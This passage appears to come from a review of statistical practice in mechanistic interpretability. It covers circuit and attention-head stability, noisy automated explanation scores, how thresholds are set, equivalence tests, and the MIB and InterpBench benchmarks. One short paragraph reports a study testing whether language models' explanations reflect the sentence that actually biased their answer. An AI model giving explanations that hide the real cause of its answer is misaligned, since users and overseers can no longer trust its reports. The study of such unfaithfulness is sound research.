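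The paper's swaps of internal activations are also weaker evidence than they appear. After swaps between frequency bands, the output matched the source's answer at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. But these swaps replaced the entire residual stream at the final position, mostly in late layers, where the model may already have worked out the answer. If it had, the output would match the source's answer however the model computed it, as it would after swapping a whole layer.

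To check that their method could detect different mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy an answer from the prompt after one cue and use a memorised table after the other. The method separated the two rules in all six models that passed a preliminary ablation test. The Jaccard index was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. But the two rules require different answers, so a circuit for one should fail on the other. The control therefore does not show that the method could separate two mechanisms that give the same answers.

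The components in the shared core provide more direct evidence. A disproportionate number of them are previous-token and induction heads, which carry out the copying. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the typical induction attention pattern were in the core. The most plausible explanation for the copying task is therefore a single mechanism with interchangeable supporting connections.

It remains unclear whether those supporting connections are search errors, alternative parts of one redundant computation or separate pathways. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* finds direct support for search noise and for several sufficient circuits, but says that testing whether the network has independent pathways would require removing multiple circuits. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest that circuits may be unstable because there is no unique explanation, or because of noise that better methods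 could remove.

### Retraining the network

These studies of prompts and settings all start from an already trained network. A new training run with different random starting weights can produce a network that performs equally well but has different attention heads. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured this variation across 26 configurations of small GPT-like models. They trained 50 copies of each two-, four- and eight-layer model and five copies of each twelve-layer model.

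One study matched each attention head in one copy of a model to the most similar head in the same layer of every other copy. Similarity was the cosine between the heads' attention patterns, averaged over 100 prompts. A head's score was the average similarity of its best matches across those copies. In an eight-layer model, the mean score was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were generally the least stable, especially in deeper models.

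Heads in the deeper models were more stable when trained with AdamW, which steadily shrinks the weights, than with Adam, and predictive performance was almost unchanged. Two laboratories using the same architecture and data could therefore find different heads because they chose different optimisers.

The scores are hard to interpret without a chance level, which is probably well above zero. Attention weights are never negative, and a head can't attend to later tokens, so even quite different heads have similar patterns on short prompts. If one head attends only to the first token and another spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far, the cosine between their patterns is 0.68 for five tokens, 0.54 for ten and 0.30 for fifty. Choosing the best match among eight or more heads raises the chance level further. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from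 5 to 50 tokens, and part of that fall may come from the measure itself.

The dip in the middle layers could also be partly an artefact. Bali and colleagues found that heads within the early and late layers resemble each other, while those in the middle layers are more distinct. A head in an early layer can therefore have a close match in another copy of the model even if its true counterpart is missing. Comparing each best match with the typical similarity between different heads in that layer would help show how much of the dip is an artefact.

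They also report that the residual stream is more stable than the heads that write to it. This may be true, but they measured the residual stream with centered kernel alignment and the heads with cosine similarity. These metrics have different chance levels, so the difference between the scores does not reliably reflect the difference in stability.

### Automated explanation scores

The evaluation itself adds variation even when the network and the feature stay the same. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this for sparse autoencoder features, using the kind of automated explanations described earlier. They compared four scores, each from a language model that judges the explanation:

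- **Simulation:** how well the judge predicts the feature's activation on each token.
- **Detection:** how well the judge identifies texts that activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing:** how well the judge recognises whether marked tokens are the ones that activate it.
- **Purity:** how far the feature's strongest activations are limited to the described concept.

They targeted about 250 features per experiment in Pythia-160M and in Apertus-8B, a larger language model. They then changed one part of the pipeline at a time and computed the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, while a value near 0 means that a feature's score in one run says almost nothing about its score in the next. Each cell gives the result for Pythia, then Apertus:

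| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of example texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explaining model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

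Variation from the random draw is the most worrying because the draw shouldn't affect how interpretable a feature is. Differences between text collections are easier to justify, since a feature for computer code may have few good examples in Wikipedia. But scores also changed substantially between two collections of general web text, where this explanation is less convincing.

Van der Ben and colleagues then compared this variation with the differences between three types of autoencoder. For every score and both models, the pipeline choices together accounted for more variance than the type of autoencoder. For the simulation score in Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. In Apertus, the type of autoencoder accounted for at most 11%. That was for the detection score, where the text collection accounted for 50%.

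Researchers can still compare autoencoders even with these shares. If the noise from the random draw is independent across features, averaging over 250 features divides its variance by 250. The largest difference between two autoencoders in Pythia was a Cohen's d of 0.44 on simulation. With about 250 features in each group, its standard error would be about 0.09, so a single study could detect it easily.

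Differences between text collections are a bigger problem for comparing results across papers because they can shift the average score. In Pythia, the mean simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four collections. The choice of score also matters: the two autoencoders that differed by 0.44 on simulation differed by only 0.01 on fuzzing.

Averaging over many features does not make the scores of individual features more stable. With a new random draw, the ten features with the highest simulation, detection or purity scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict, or less. A researcher who picks the best-scoring features for closer study may therefore pick almost entirely different ones after another draw. Van der Ben and colleagues found that explanations stayed similar even when their scores changed substantially, so comparing the wording of the explanations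 would not reveal the problem.

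## Where thresholds come from and whether fixed ones can work

Researchers often have to turn a score into a decision, such as whether to draw a connection between two components or call a circuit stable. The meaning of a passing score depends on the source of the cut-off, which may be convention, calibration against a null distribution, a commitment made before the analysis, or the practical consequences of being wrong.

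### Convention

Wang calls a pair of neurons a "wire" if the cosine between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads is at least 0.5, ignoring the sign. The choice of 0.5 does not follow from the chance level, which is far lower:

| Cut-off | Pairs that chance would produce in GPT-2 small | Pairs in the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 14 | 140,927 |
| 0.23 | 0.07 | 78,861 |
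| 0.30 | 0.00000001 | 26,100 |
| 0.50 | Practically none | 2,066 |

Any cut-off from 0.23 upwards excludes practically all chance alignments, but the number of wires falls by a factor of 38 between 0.23 and 0.50. A count such as "GPT-2 small has 2,066 wires" therefore depends heavily on the cut-off used to define a wire. Wang reports the counts at several cut-offs, so readers can choose their own.

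The same cut-off is also stricter in wider models, where chance cosines are smaller. For random directions, a cosine of 0.5 is 14 standard deviations from zero in GPT-2 small and 32 in Pythia-6.9B. Wires are about 240 times rarer among candidate pairs in Pythia-6.9B than in GPT-2 small, but part of that gap may come from the stricter test. It is fairer to compare the three models that have a width of 768 and the same number of candidate pairs. Of these, GPT-2 small has 2,066 wires, Pythia-160m has 725 and GPT-Neo-125M has 376.

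A cosine of 0.5 is also used as a cut-off for matching autoencoder features. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained autoencoders on separately trained copies of Pythia-70m. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of features had a match above 0.5 in another copy, and the average best match was above 0.9. Yet at most sites inside the network, using an autoencoder trained on one copy to reconstruct another's activations was less accurate than predicting their average. McCann attributes this to a random rotation of internal coordinates between copies.

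But a random rotation should also have destroyed the matches. Among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the best match for a given direction has a cosine of only about 0.16. The features may therefore have matched for some other reason, such as the autoencoders having started from the same random weights. Training them from different starting weights would test this.

### Calibration against a null

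Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, classify attention heads by function without running the model. They use a head's weights to compute which output tokens it promotes most for each input token. For a relation such as country to capital, the head's score is the share of known pairs in which the capital is among the ten tokens the head promotes most for the country. They count a head as implementing the relation if it scores at least 15%.

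They checked this cut-off on random matrices whose entries had the same mean and standard deviation as those of the trained heads in each layer. In GPT-2 XL, 5 random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads, so chance might account for about 2% of the heads that passed. No random matrix passed in the other five models.

This supports a 15% cut-off, but Elhelo and Geva say that the experiment could also have justified lower ones, and that they chose 15% so that a head would cover a substantial fraction of the pairs. The null therefore sets only a minimum, and how far above it to put the threshold is a judgement. A stricter null might raise that minimum, because a trained head uses at most 64 of GPT-2 XL's 1,600 dimensions, while a matrix of independent random entries spreads its weight over all of them.

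The 15% cut-off is not equally strict for every relation. With the Pythia vocabulary, it means 5 of 32 country–capital pairs but 65 of 432 copying pairs, so a few lucky hits matter more on the shorter list. Elhelo and Geva do adapt the rule for Llama-3.1, counting the top 25 tokens for most relations instead of the top ten, because its larger vocabulary has more ways to express the same concept. This also keeps the probability of a random hit at about 1 in 5,000.

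### Bars set before the analysis

McCann set four numerical bars before analysing a small transformer that checks nested brackets. The aim was to test whether a written description of the network's parts was correct. McCann also applied the bars to four retrained copies, after aligning their weights with the original as closely as possible:

| Measure | Bar | Original network | Retrained copies |
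|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in outputs (KL divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174, fails | Three pass, one fails at 0.00019 |
| Difference in weights (largest mean squared error) | Below 0.001 | 0, passes | 0.26–0.30, all fail |
| Correlation of predicted and measured effects of altering components | Above 0.99 | 0.9996, passes | 0.52–0.69, all fail |
| Correlation of predicted and measured losses after removing components | Above 0.99 | 0.9997, passes | Same measurement as the row above |

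McCann acknowledges that the original network's three passes are trivial. The description consists of that network's own weights, slightly rearranged and labelled, so it was almost certain to match them. Two substantive claims failed. The network's outputs missed the threshold by a factor of 1.74, and the description did not predict what each component does in the retrained copies.

McCann reported the first failure as a near miss and did not change the threshold. For comparison, McCann built a decoy by damaging the part of the network that indicates how deeply the brackets are nested. The decoy's divergence was 977 times the real network's, so a miss by a factor of 1.74 is relatively small.

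Fixing the threshold is not enough if the measurement can still change. McCann's first method for predicting the effects of components gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59, well below the threshold. McCann had good technical reasons for replacing it, but the new method was bound to pass because it is mathematically equivalent to the measurement, apart from small numerical errors. It gave correlations above 0.9995 in every copy when predicting that copy's own effects.

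Correlation is also a weak test here, because it would be perfect even if every prediction were half the true effect. One large effect can dominate it too, which is a risk because removing one head raised the loss by 23 while removing some others changed almost nothing.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, fixed both the measurements and the decision rule before seeing the test data. The study tested whether a language model uses the real cause of its answer when it explains that answer. The cause was a sentence attributing a wrong answer to an expert, which made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that answer. Eftekharizadeh found an internal direction that encodes which answer the sentence named, edited the activations along it, and measured the effect on the explanation. The effect was scaled so that 1 equals the effect of changing the sentence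 itself.

The claim had to meet three conditions:

- The 95% interval for the direction's effect excludes zero.
- A null direction produces less than half as large an effect, even at the upper end of the 95% interval for the ratio.
- The 95% interval for the null direction's own effect lies between −0.10 and 0.10.

In the most promising of the three main models, the direction had a clearly larger effect than a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of that effect, so the claim failed. A fourth model met all the conditions on one measure, but Eftekharizadeh noted a possible confound, because the edits along the real and null directions differed in size.

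### Practical consequences

A threshold based on consequences depends on how the result will be used. For example, if engineers want a circuit to warn them when a model will answer wrongly, the number of missed warnings they can accept depends on how much harm each one does. Thresholds of this kind are hard to find in interpretability research.

Eftekharizadeh's range of ±0.10 comes closest, because it expresses a negligible effect as a fraction of what a real change to the prompt would do. But the rule sets no minimum for the effect that supports the claim. In Qwen3-8B, one effect was only 0.0001 times the effect of changing the sentence, yet its interval excluded zero. That model did not pass, but an effect that small could pass if the null effects were even smaller.

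### A proposed standard for stable circuits

Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples, and adding a caveat about the structure of any circuit that falls short. They describe the number as tentative and say that principled thresholds need wider discussion. Their own overall bootstrap average is 0.561. Their other two overall averages are also below 0.8, though the proposal applies only to the bootstrap average.

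For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.8 means that they share 89% of their connections. This is hard to reach for small circuits, but circuits that each contain 90% of the network would score above 0.8 by chance alone. A researcher could therefore reach 0.8 just by reporting larger circuits.

Adjusting the index for chance would fix that problem, but a circuit can also be stable without explaining much. A search that returned the same connections regardless of the data would score 1.00. The proposal is therefore more useful for encouraging researchers to report stability than for testing whether a circuit is right.

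### Precedents from statistics

Cohen proposed the best-known labels for effect sizes in *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences* (1969), calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. He meant them as a fallback for researchers who had no better basis for planning a study, but many later used them to judge results.

Critics objected that the same d can mean different things in different fields. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, proposed calling an effect of 0.2 large for programmes that aim to raise test scores, because trials in education rarely find larger effects and even modest gains can be worth their cost.

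The labels would cause similar problems in interpretability. Suppose removing a head lowers a model's preference for the right answer by 2 units on average. If that preference has a standard deviation of 4 units across prompts, d is 0.5, a medium effect. On a more uniform set of prompts, where the standard deviation is 1 unit, the same average effect gives a d of 2, far above the threshold for a large effect. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends starting with the effect in natural units and using the p-value only as support.

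The 0.05 significance level has a similar history. Fisher described it in 1925 as a convenient limit, and it became a condition for publication in many fields. Statisticians have not agreed on a replacement. *Redefine Statistical Significance* (Benjamin, Berger and colleagues, 2018) proposed 0.005 for claims of new discoveries, because a p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence. *Justify Your Alpha* (Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues, 2018) replied that researchers should choose a level for each study and defend it. *Retire Statistical Significance* (Amrhein, Greenland and McShane, 2019) proposed that researchers stop sorting results into significant and non-significant altogether.

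A stricter significance level would require more computation in Monte Carlo tests, since a level of 0.005 needs at least 199 null versions of the network instead of 19. It would also do little to stop trivial differences from passing when researchers can easily generate many prompts.

### The argument over fixed thresholds

The main argument for a fixed threshold is that it allows a claim to fail. McCann notes that without one, researchers can quietly weaken a claim after seeing the results, for example from "this circuit performs the task" to "this circuit contributes to the task". A shared threshold can also make papers easier to compare, provided they use the same measurement. Anyone who draws a map of connections also has to decide which ones to leave out.

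The main argument against fixed thresholds is that chance levels differ between models, tasks and sample sizes. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* describes a research programme that abandoned a fixed cut-off for this reason. The programme had rejected text positions with a participation ratio below 30. This ratio estimates how many directions a set of activations effectively varies along. But with 64 samples the ratio cannot exceed 63, and some positions failed with values of 22 to 29 even though they exceeded their own null. The new rule compares each position with a shuffled version of the same data, among other references.

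The same programme also had a fixed threshold that worked once the researchers corrected it. They split a signal into contributions from individual components and divided the sum of the contributions by the actual signal, which should give 1. Their original rule required a ratio of at least 0.90, so it accepted a ratio of 3.05 caused by a missing normalisation step. They changed the accepted range to 0.90–1.10, and the ratio was 0.9999 after they corrected the calculation. A fixed range makes sense here because the correct ratio is 1 in every model. Composition scores, Jaccard indices and most faithfulness scores have no comparable reference value for judging whether an imperfect result is acceptable.

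Thresholds also encourage gaming. A researcher who needs a faithfulness of 0.85 can enlarge the circuit, change the ablation or lower the floor until the score passes. Committing to these choices in advance helps, but the researcher can still commit to settings known to give high scores.

Finally, a cut-off discards information. A threshold of 0.80 separates scores of 0.79 and 0.81 but groups 0.81 with 0.99. The programme made a version of this mistake when it studied which internal features affect a model's refusals. With 11 pairs of prompts, one intervention exceeded its minimum detectable effect and another did not, and the researchers treated this as a difference in kind. When they then compared effect sizes directly, using 23 pairs, they found a difference of degree: an intervention restricted to moral features had about a third of the effect of the full intervention.

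Most of these objections apply to fixed numbers, and a fixed rule can avoid some of them. For example, the rule "at least halfway from the null to a perfect score" gives a different raw cut-off for each model but means the same thing for all of them.

### The smallest effect that matters

Researchers can also decide, before collecting data, the smallest effect that would matter for their claim, which psychologists call the smallest effect size of interest. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) shows how to use it to support the absence of a meaningful effect, which a non-significant result cannot do. The researcher sets a lower and an upper bound and tests whether the data rule out effects outside them. In an example from the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, the smallest effect of interest is 0.5, so the bounds are −0.5 and 0.5.

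The same quantity can support a positive claim. *Simulation-Based Power Analyses for the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* describes minimum-effect tests, which ask whether an effect is large enough to be meaningful. At the 5% level, a researcher can carry out both kinds of test with a 90% confidence interval. If the smallest effect that matters is 10 percentage points, the possible results include:

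| 90% interval for the effect | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 12 to 20 points | Large enough to matter |
| 2 to 6 points | Real, but too small to matter |
| −3 to 4 points | Possibly zero, and too small to matter |
| 4 to 14 points | Real, but possibly too small to matter |

An ordinary significance test would put the first, second and fourth results in the same category.

### An example with a circuit

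Suppose a team claims that a circuit accounts for most of a model's ability to complete sentences with the right name. The team swaps out the activations outside the circuit and measures how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model. Random circuits of the same size match the full model on 60% of prompts.

The word "most" implies a threshold. The circuit should cover more than half the distance from 0.60 to 1.00, so it has to score above 0.80. The smallest effect that matters is therefore 20 percentage points above the null. The team writes this down, along with the type of ablation and the size of the circuit, and then tests the circuit on new, independent prompts. The results might be:

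| Matching answers | Score | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 of 400 | 0.85 | 0.82–0.88 | The circuit accounts for most of the behaviour |
| 85 of 100 | 0.85 | 0.79–0.91 | Better than the null, but the claim is unresolved |
| 288 of 400 | 0.72 | 0.68–0.76 | Better than the null, but the claim fails |
| 6,200 of 10,000 | 0.62 | 0.61–0.63 | Highly significant, but the claim fails clearly |

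If random circuits in another model matched on 90% of prompts, the same rule would require a score above 0.95. On the adjusted scale introduced for interchange intervention accuracy, the threshold is 0.5 in both models.

The team might also claim that one connection in the circuit is unnecessary. Before testing, it decides that a loss of less than 3 percentage points would not matter. When it removes the connection, 6 of the 400 prompts stop matching and 2 others start to match. The net loss is 1 point, with a 90% interval from about −0.2 to 2.2. The whole interval is within 3 points of zero, so the data support the claim. With a limit of 2 points, the result would have been inconclusive, even though the loss is not significantly different from zero.

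The intervals account for variation in the choice of test prompts but not in the search that found the circuit. As with any faithfulness score, the result also does not show whether the network has a second pathway.

Readers may also disagree that half the distance is enough. A reader who wants the circuit to cover three quarters of it would require a score above 0.90. Because the team reported the null and the interval of 0.82–0.88, that reader can see that the circuit falls short.

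## Comparing and combining results across studies

Papers in mechanistic interpretability mostly compare their own scores, either for one method against another or for a trained network against a control, on the same model and data. To compare results from different papers, researchers need shared tests or reports that include the numbers needed for the comparison. They can also use those numbers to pool estimates from several studies, which is called meta-analysis.

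### Comparisons within one study

Suppose a team scores two circuits in GPT-2 small on the same prompts, with the same ablation and floor, and gets faithfulness scores of 0.85 and 0.75. An unusual batch of prompts would probably have shifted both scores, so much of its influence cancels in the difference. The team can conclude that the first circuit did better under these conditions, even if neither score is very informative by itself.

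A comparison's conclusion holds only for the conditions tested. Geng and colleagues showed that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of two circuits. The choice of baseline also matters, since a new method may beat one that nobody tuned.

If the 0.75 came from a second team's circuit in Llama-3.1 8B, differences in method could explain the gap, so nobody could tell whether the mechanism contributes more in GPT-2 small. This situation is normal, according to *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey that found that most studies use ad-hoc evaluations.

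### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

A shared benchmark extends the within-study comparison to many teams. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up two public leaderboards, one for methods that find circuits and one for methods that locate the variables of a hypothesised algorithm. The benchmark fixes most of the choices that usually differ between papers:

| Choice | What MIB fixes |
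|---|---|
| Tasks | Name completion, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, plus facts about cities for the variables |
| Models | GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B |
| Swaps | Each prompt has set counterfactual inputs, which supply the replacement activations |
| Data | Training, validation and public test sets, and a private test set that researchers cannot see |
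| Scores | CPR and CMD for circuits, and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for most variables |

Fixing the counterfactual inputs matters because they partly define the task. If they replace one name with a random name, the test measures whether the model prefers the right name to a random one.

The benchmark requires a circuit method to rank the network's connections or components by importance. It then builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network, and measures the faithfulness of each. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1. CPR is higher when the circuits perform the task strongly, while CMD is lower when they behave like the full model, with 0 being the best score.

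A reference value for CMD is 0.75, the score of a method whose circuits recover nothing until they include the whole network. For such a method, the distance from 1 is 1 for every size up to 50%. The benchmark measures no sizes between 50% and 100%, so it draws a straight line there, and the distance averages 0.5. CMD is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Random circuits tested by Mueller and colleagues scored close to this, at 0.68 to 0.75.

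CMD is a poor measure of which method finds the best small circuits. The circuits a person could hope to study have less than 1% of the connections, so they account for only about 1% of the range of sizes. A method whose circuits were useless below 1% and perfect at every larger size would have a CMD of about 0.01.

On average, the best circuit method was a version of edge attribution patching (EAP) that uses integrated gradients, which average gradients over several steps between two inputs. Computing each connection's effect exactly did not always do better, perhaps because it still tests connections one at a time. Methods that select whole components scored poorly because keeping a component counts as keeping all its outgoing connections.

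For variables, each cell below gives the IIA in Gemma-2 2B as a percentage, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Method | Position of the right choice | The answer itself | Carried digit in addition | Country of a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 77 (93) | 95 (97) | 31 (35) | 57 (67) |
| Selected neurons | 63 (84) | 84 (99) | 33 (43) | 53 (65) |
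| Selected autoencoder features | 51 (65) | 73 (90) | 32 (44) | 49 (56) |
| Whole activation vector | 44 (77) | 61 (100) | 29 (35) | 49 (57) |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS works best and that sparse autoencoder features are no better than ordinary neurons. The second finding matters because many researchers had adopted autoencoders expecting their features to be better units of analysis. This finding applies to variables that researchers specified in advance, but people often use autoencoders to look for concepts they have not thought of.

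### Results since the benchmark appeared

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on the benchmark. Three teams entered eight circuit methods, and the organisers found no clear winner because the best method depended on which score was used.

One team's paper, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), combines several existing methods into an ensemble and describes it as having the lowest CMD and the highest CPR. On the three combinations of model and task the team entered, the ensemble's CMD averages 0.03 in the organisers' figures, the same as one of the benchmark's original baselines. Its advantage over that baseline in CPR was clearer, at 2.43 against 1.82 on name completion in GPT-2 small. The team says it is unclear whether the gains extend to other benchmarks or models.

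A CPR above 1 means that, on average across sizes, the circuits' outputs favor the right answer more strongly than the full model's do. In Gemma-2 2B, one baseline has a CPR of 3.20 on name completion. CMD cannot be smaller than the gap between CPR and 1, so those circuits must have a CMD of at least 2.20, but the reported CMD for the same method is 0.04. The two scores must therefore come from different sets of circuits, both built from the method's rankings.

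*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) found a similar conflict between CPR and CMD when it compared two newer methods, MAttr and its own JuntaLearner, on twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model. Its average CMD was about 0.92, compared with about 0.24 for JuntaLearner, and was worse than the 0.75 of a method that recovers nothing until it includes the full network. A reader who saw only one score would choose the wrong method for the purpose the other score serves.

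Other 2026 results show how small differences become claims of a new best method:

- *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* calls its gradient-based method, RelP, the best attribution method on the benchmark. In Llama-3.1 8B, RelP and plain EAP both have an average CMD of 0.08. Averaging the published task scores gives 0.084 for RelP and 0.080 for EAP. The RelP figures are also for the best of several variants.
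- *From Directions to Regions* (2026) reports that describing activations by local regions beats other unsupervised methods at locating variables and often rivals supervised ones. It used the validation data, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from the private test set.
- *Programmable Semantic Interventions* adds a useful control that the original tables lack, a random subspace of the same size at the same place in the network. Most of its scores come from a single run. At the one place where the researchers ran the method three times, the spread was ±0.9 percentage points.

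That spread covers only the variation between runs. Each test pair counted for 0.8 points, which implies about 125 pairs. With 125 independent pairs and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error from the choice of pairs is 2.7 points. A lead of two or three points could easily disappear on new pairs, although comparing both methods on the same pairs would be more precise.

### Networks with a known circuit

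Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary language model, so researchers can't tell whether a high-scoring circuit is right. For *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built networks with known circuits. They used an existing compiler, Tracr, to turn small programs into transformers. Compiled transformers are poor test cases because most of their weights are zero, so they trained new networks to follow the same circuits.

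Their training builds on the 2022 method that rewards successful swaps. That method never tests the components that should play no part, so a network can pass every swap while those components compute some of the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap activations in those components and penalise any change in the output. They trained the main networks until both kinds of swap gave the expected output every time on validation data. The collection has 86 networks, and the paper uses 16 of them for its main tests.

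When the circuit is known, researchers can count errors. Gupta and colleagues found strong evidence that ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, outperforms a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand were much less clear.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) used the 16 networks to test a faster search method. The new method made the same number of errors as EAP with integrated gradients on 11 networks and differed by at most one connection on the other five. Both methods got a little over two connections wrong per network, mostly by missing true ones. The paper calls this comparable accuracy and explicitly does not claim statistical equivalence, which would need the kind of test described in the previous section.

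MIB includes one network of this type, trained on name completion. The score for it is the AUROC, here the probability that a method ranks a true connection above a false one:

| Method | CMD in GPT-2 small (lower is better) | AUROC on the known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact effects, with swaps | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| EAP with swaps | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| EAP with integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |
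| EAP with means | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.44 |

The method with the best CMD in this table has the worst AUROC, while EAP with means has a poor CMD and a good AUROC. The columns come from different networks, and Mueller and colleagues ran the exact method on fewer examples, so this doesn't prove that CMD is misleading. Computing both scores on the same network would test this directly. A random ranking should have an AUROC of 0.50 on average, but its AUROC over three runs was 0.44, so differences of a few hundredths on this network may be noise.

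Networks with known circuits could also help researchers interpret faithfulness scores. A researcher could start with the true circuit, remove or add one connection at a time, and record how the score falls. A score of 0.85 would then correspond to a typical number of missing or extra connections, at least in networks of this kind.

It is uncertain how far such a scale would apply to ordinary models. Each InterpBench network performs only one task, and Gupta and colleagues note that the networks have too few features to show superposition, the packing of many features into fewer dimensions. Training also confines each network's computation to one circuit, while ordinary models may have several redundant circuits.

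### What a better rank leaves open

The top method on a leaderboard may still perform poorly. Mueller and colleagues describe every Gemma-2 result for the carried digit in the table of IIA scores as at chance, including the highest, 44%.

The scores for cities also need a null. Half of the test prompts ask about a different attribute from the one the researcher swaps, so the answers to those prompts should not change. A swap that did nothing would be right about half the time. With a null of 0.50, the best-layer score of 0.67 for DAS becomes an adjusted IIA of 0.34, and the layer average of 0.57 becomes 0.14.

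*PLOT* criticises mixing these two kinds of pair and reports them separately. A method that has found nothing then scores well on the pairs where nothing should change and badly on the others, instead of getting a respectable average.

The scores for "the answer itself" have the opposite problem. Swapping the whole activation vector scored 100% at the best layer and DAS scored 97%, but the whole-vector swap doesn't identify which part of the vector holds the answer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares every method's effect with that of the whole-vector swap. This is a sensible check when a method swaps only a few dimensions, because if they move the output further than the entire vector does, the method may be creating part of the effect. It is less suitable when the test requires the method to separate several variables within the vector.

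Benchmark scores also do not show whether a mechanism is stronger in one model than in another. The same method has a CMD of 0.03 for name completion in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in Llama-3.1 8B. This could mean that the method works better on Llama, that Llama's behaviour depends on fewer connections, or that the same percentage of connections makes a much larger circuit in Llama.

Most circuit benchmarks test whether a method finds the right components, not whether an explanation of what those components do is correct. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds a test of explanations on the InterpBench networks, where each component's function is known.

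### Proposals for reporting and auditing

Benchmarks cover only a few tasks, so most results will still come from studies with their own designs. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) begins with two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting explanations. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed.

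Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms of published work. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, such as running each method on a null baseline or testing on random examples instead of chosen ones. They cite MIAME as a precedent, a 2001 standard for the minimum information biologists should report about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. They want the guidelines to be minimal and open to revision, and they warn against treating them as a checklist for correctness. The platform needs active users, and they acknowledge that they do not have them yet.

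Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, focus on causal claims. Such a claim needs identification assumptions, the conditions under which a result supports it. For example, a swap shows that a head normally carries certain information only if the swap does not switch on a pathway that the network otherwise leaves unused. They audited ten well-known papers on circuits, autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing:

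| What they coded | Result |
|---|---|
| Claim in the abstract | 2 explicitly causal without stating a basis, 8 implicitly causal |
| Assumptions in the main text | 0 with a dedicated section, 6 with partial discussion, 4 with none |
| Attempts to falsify the claim | 0 with a direct test, 3 with a partial check, 7 with none |
| Treating a validation score as proof of the causal claim | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

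The two papers that separated scores from assumptions were both about how such scores fail. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and a single coder judged them all, so the counts are not estimates for the whole field.

Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers. Neither coder found a section on assumptions in any paper, but this is weak evidence because they read only titles, abstracts and basic details, where such a section could not appear. The coders agreed little on how far the papers disclosed their assumptions (Cohen's kappa 0.26). The number of papers that treated a score as proof was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. The ten-paper audit is better evidence, and it supports the modest conclusion that some of the field's best-known papers leave readers to work out the assumptions for themselves.

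Lin and Liu ask authors to state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, number the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. This protocol would have helped with the IOI circuit, whose discoverers did not state the assumption that their interventions leave parallel pathways inactive. But it would not make two scores comparable, because it does not require a null, an interval or an effect size.

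### A minimum report

A paper should report what another researcher would need in order to use its result. The example here is Study A, an invented study that tests a circuit for name completion.

| Item | Example from Study A | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity estimated | Share of prompts on which the circuit gives the model's answer, with everything else swapped | Checking that two studies measured the same thing |
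| Raw score | 0.85 | Recomputing the effect on another scale |
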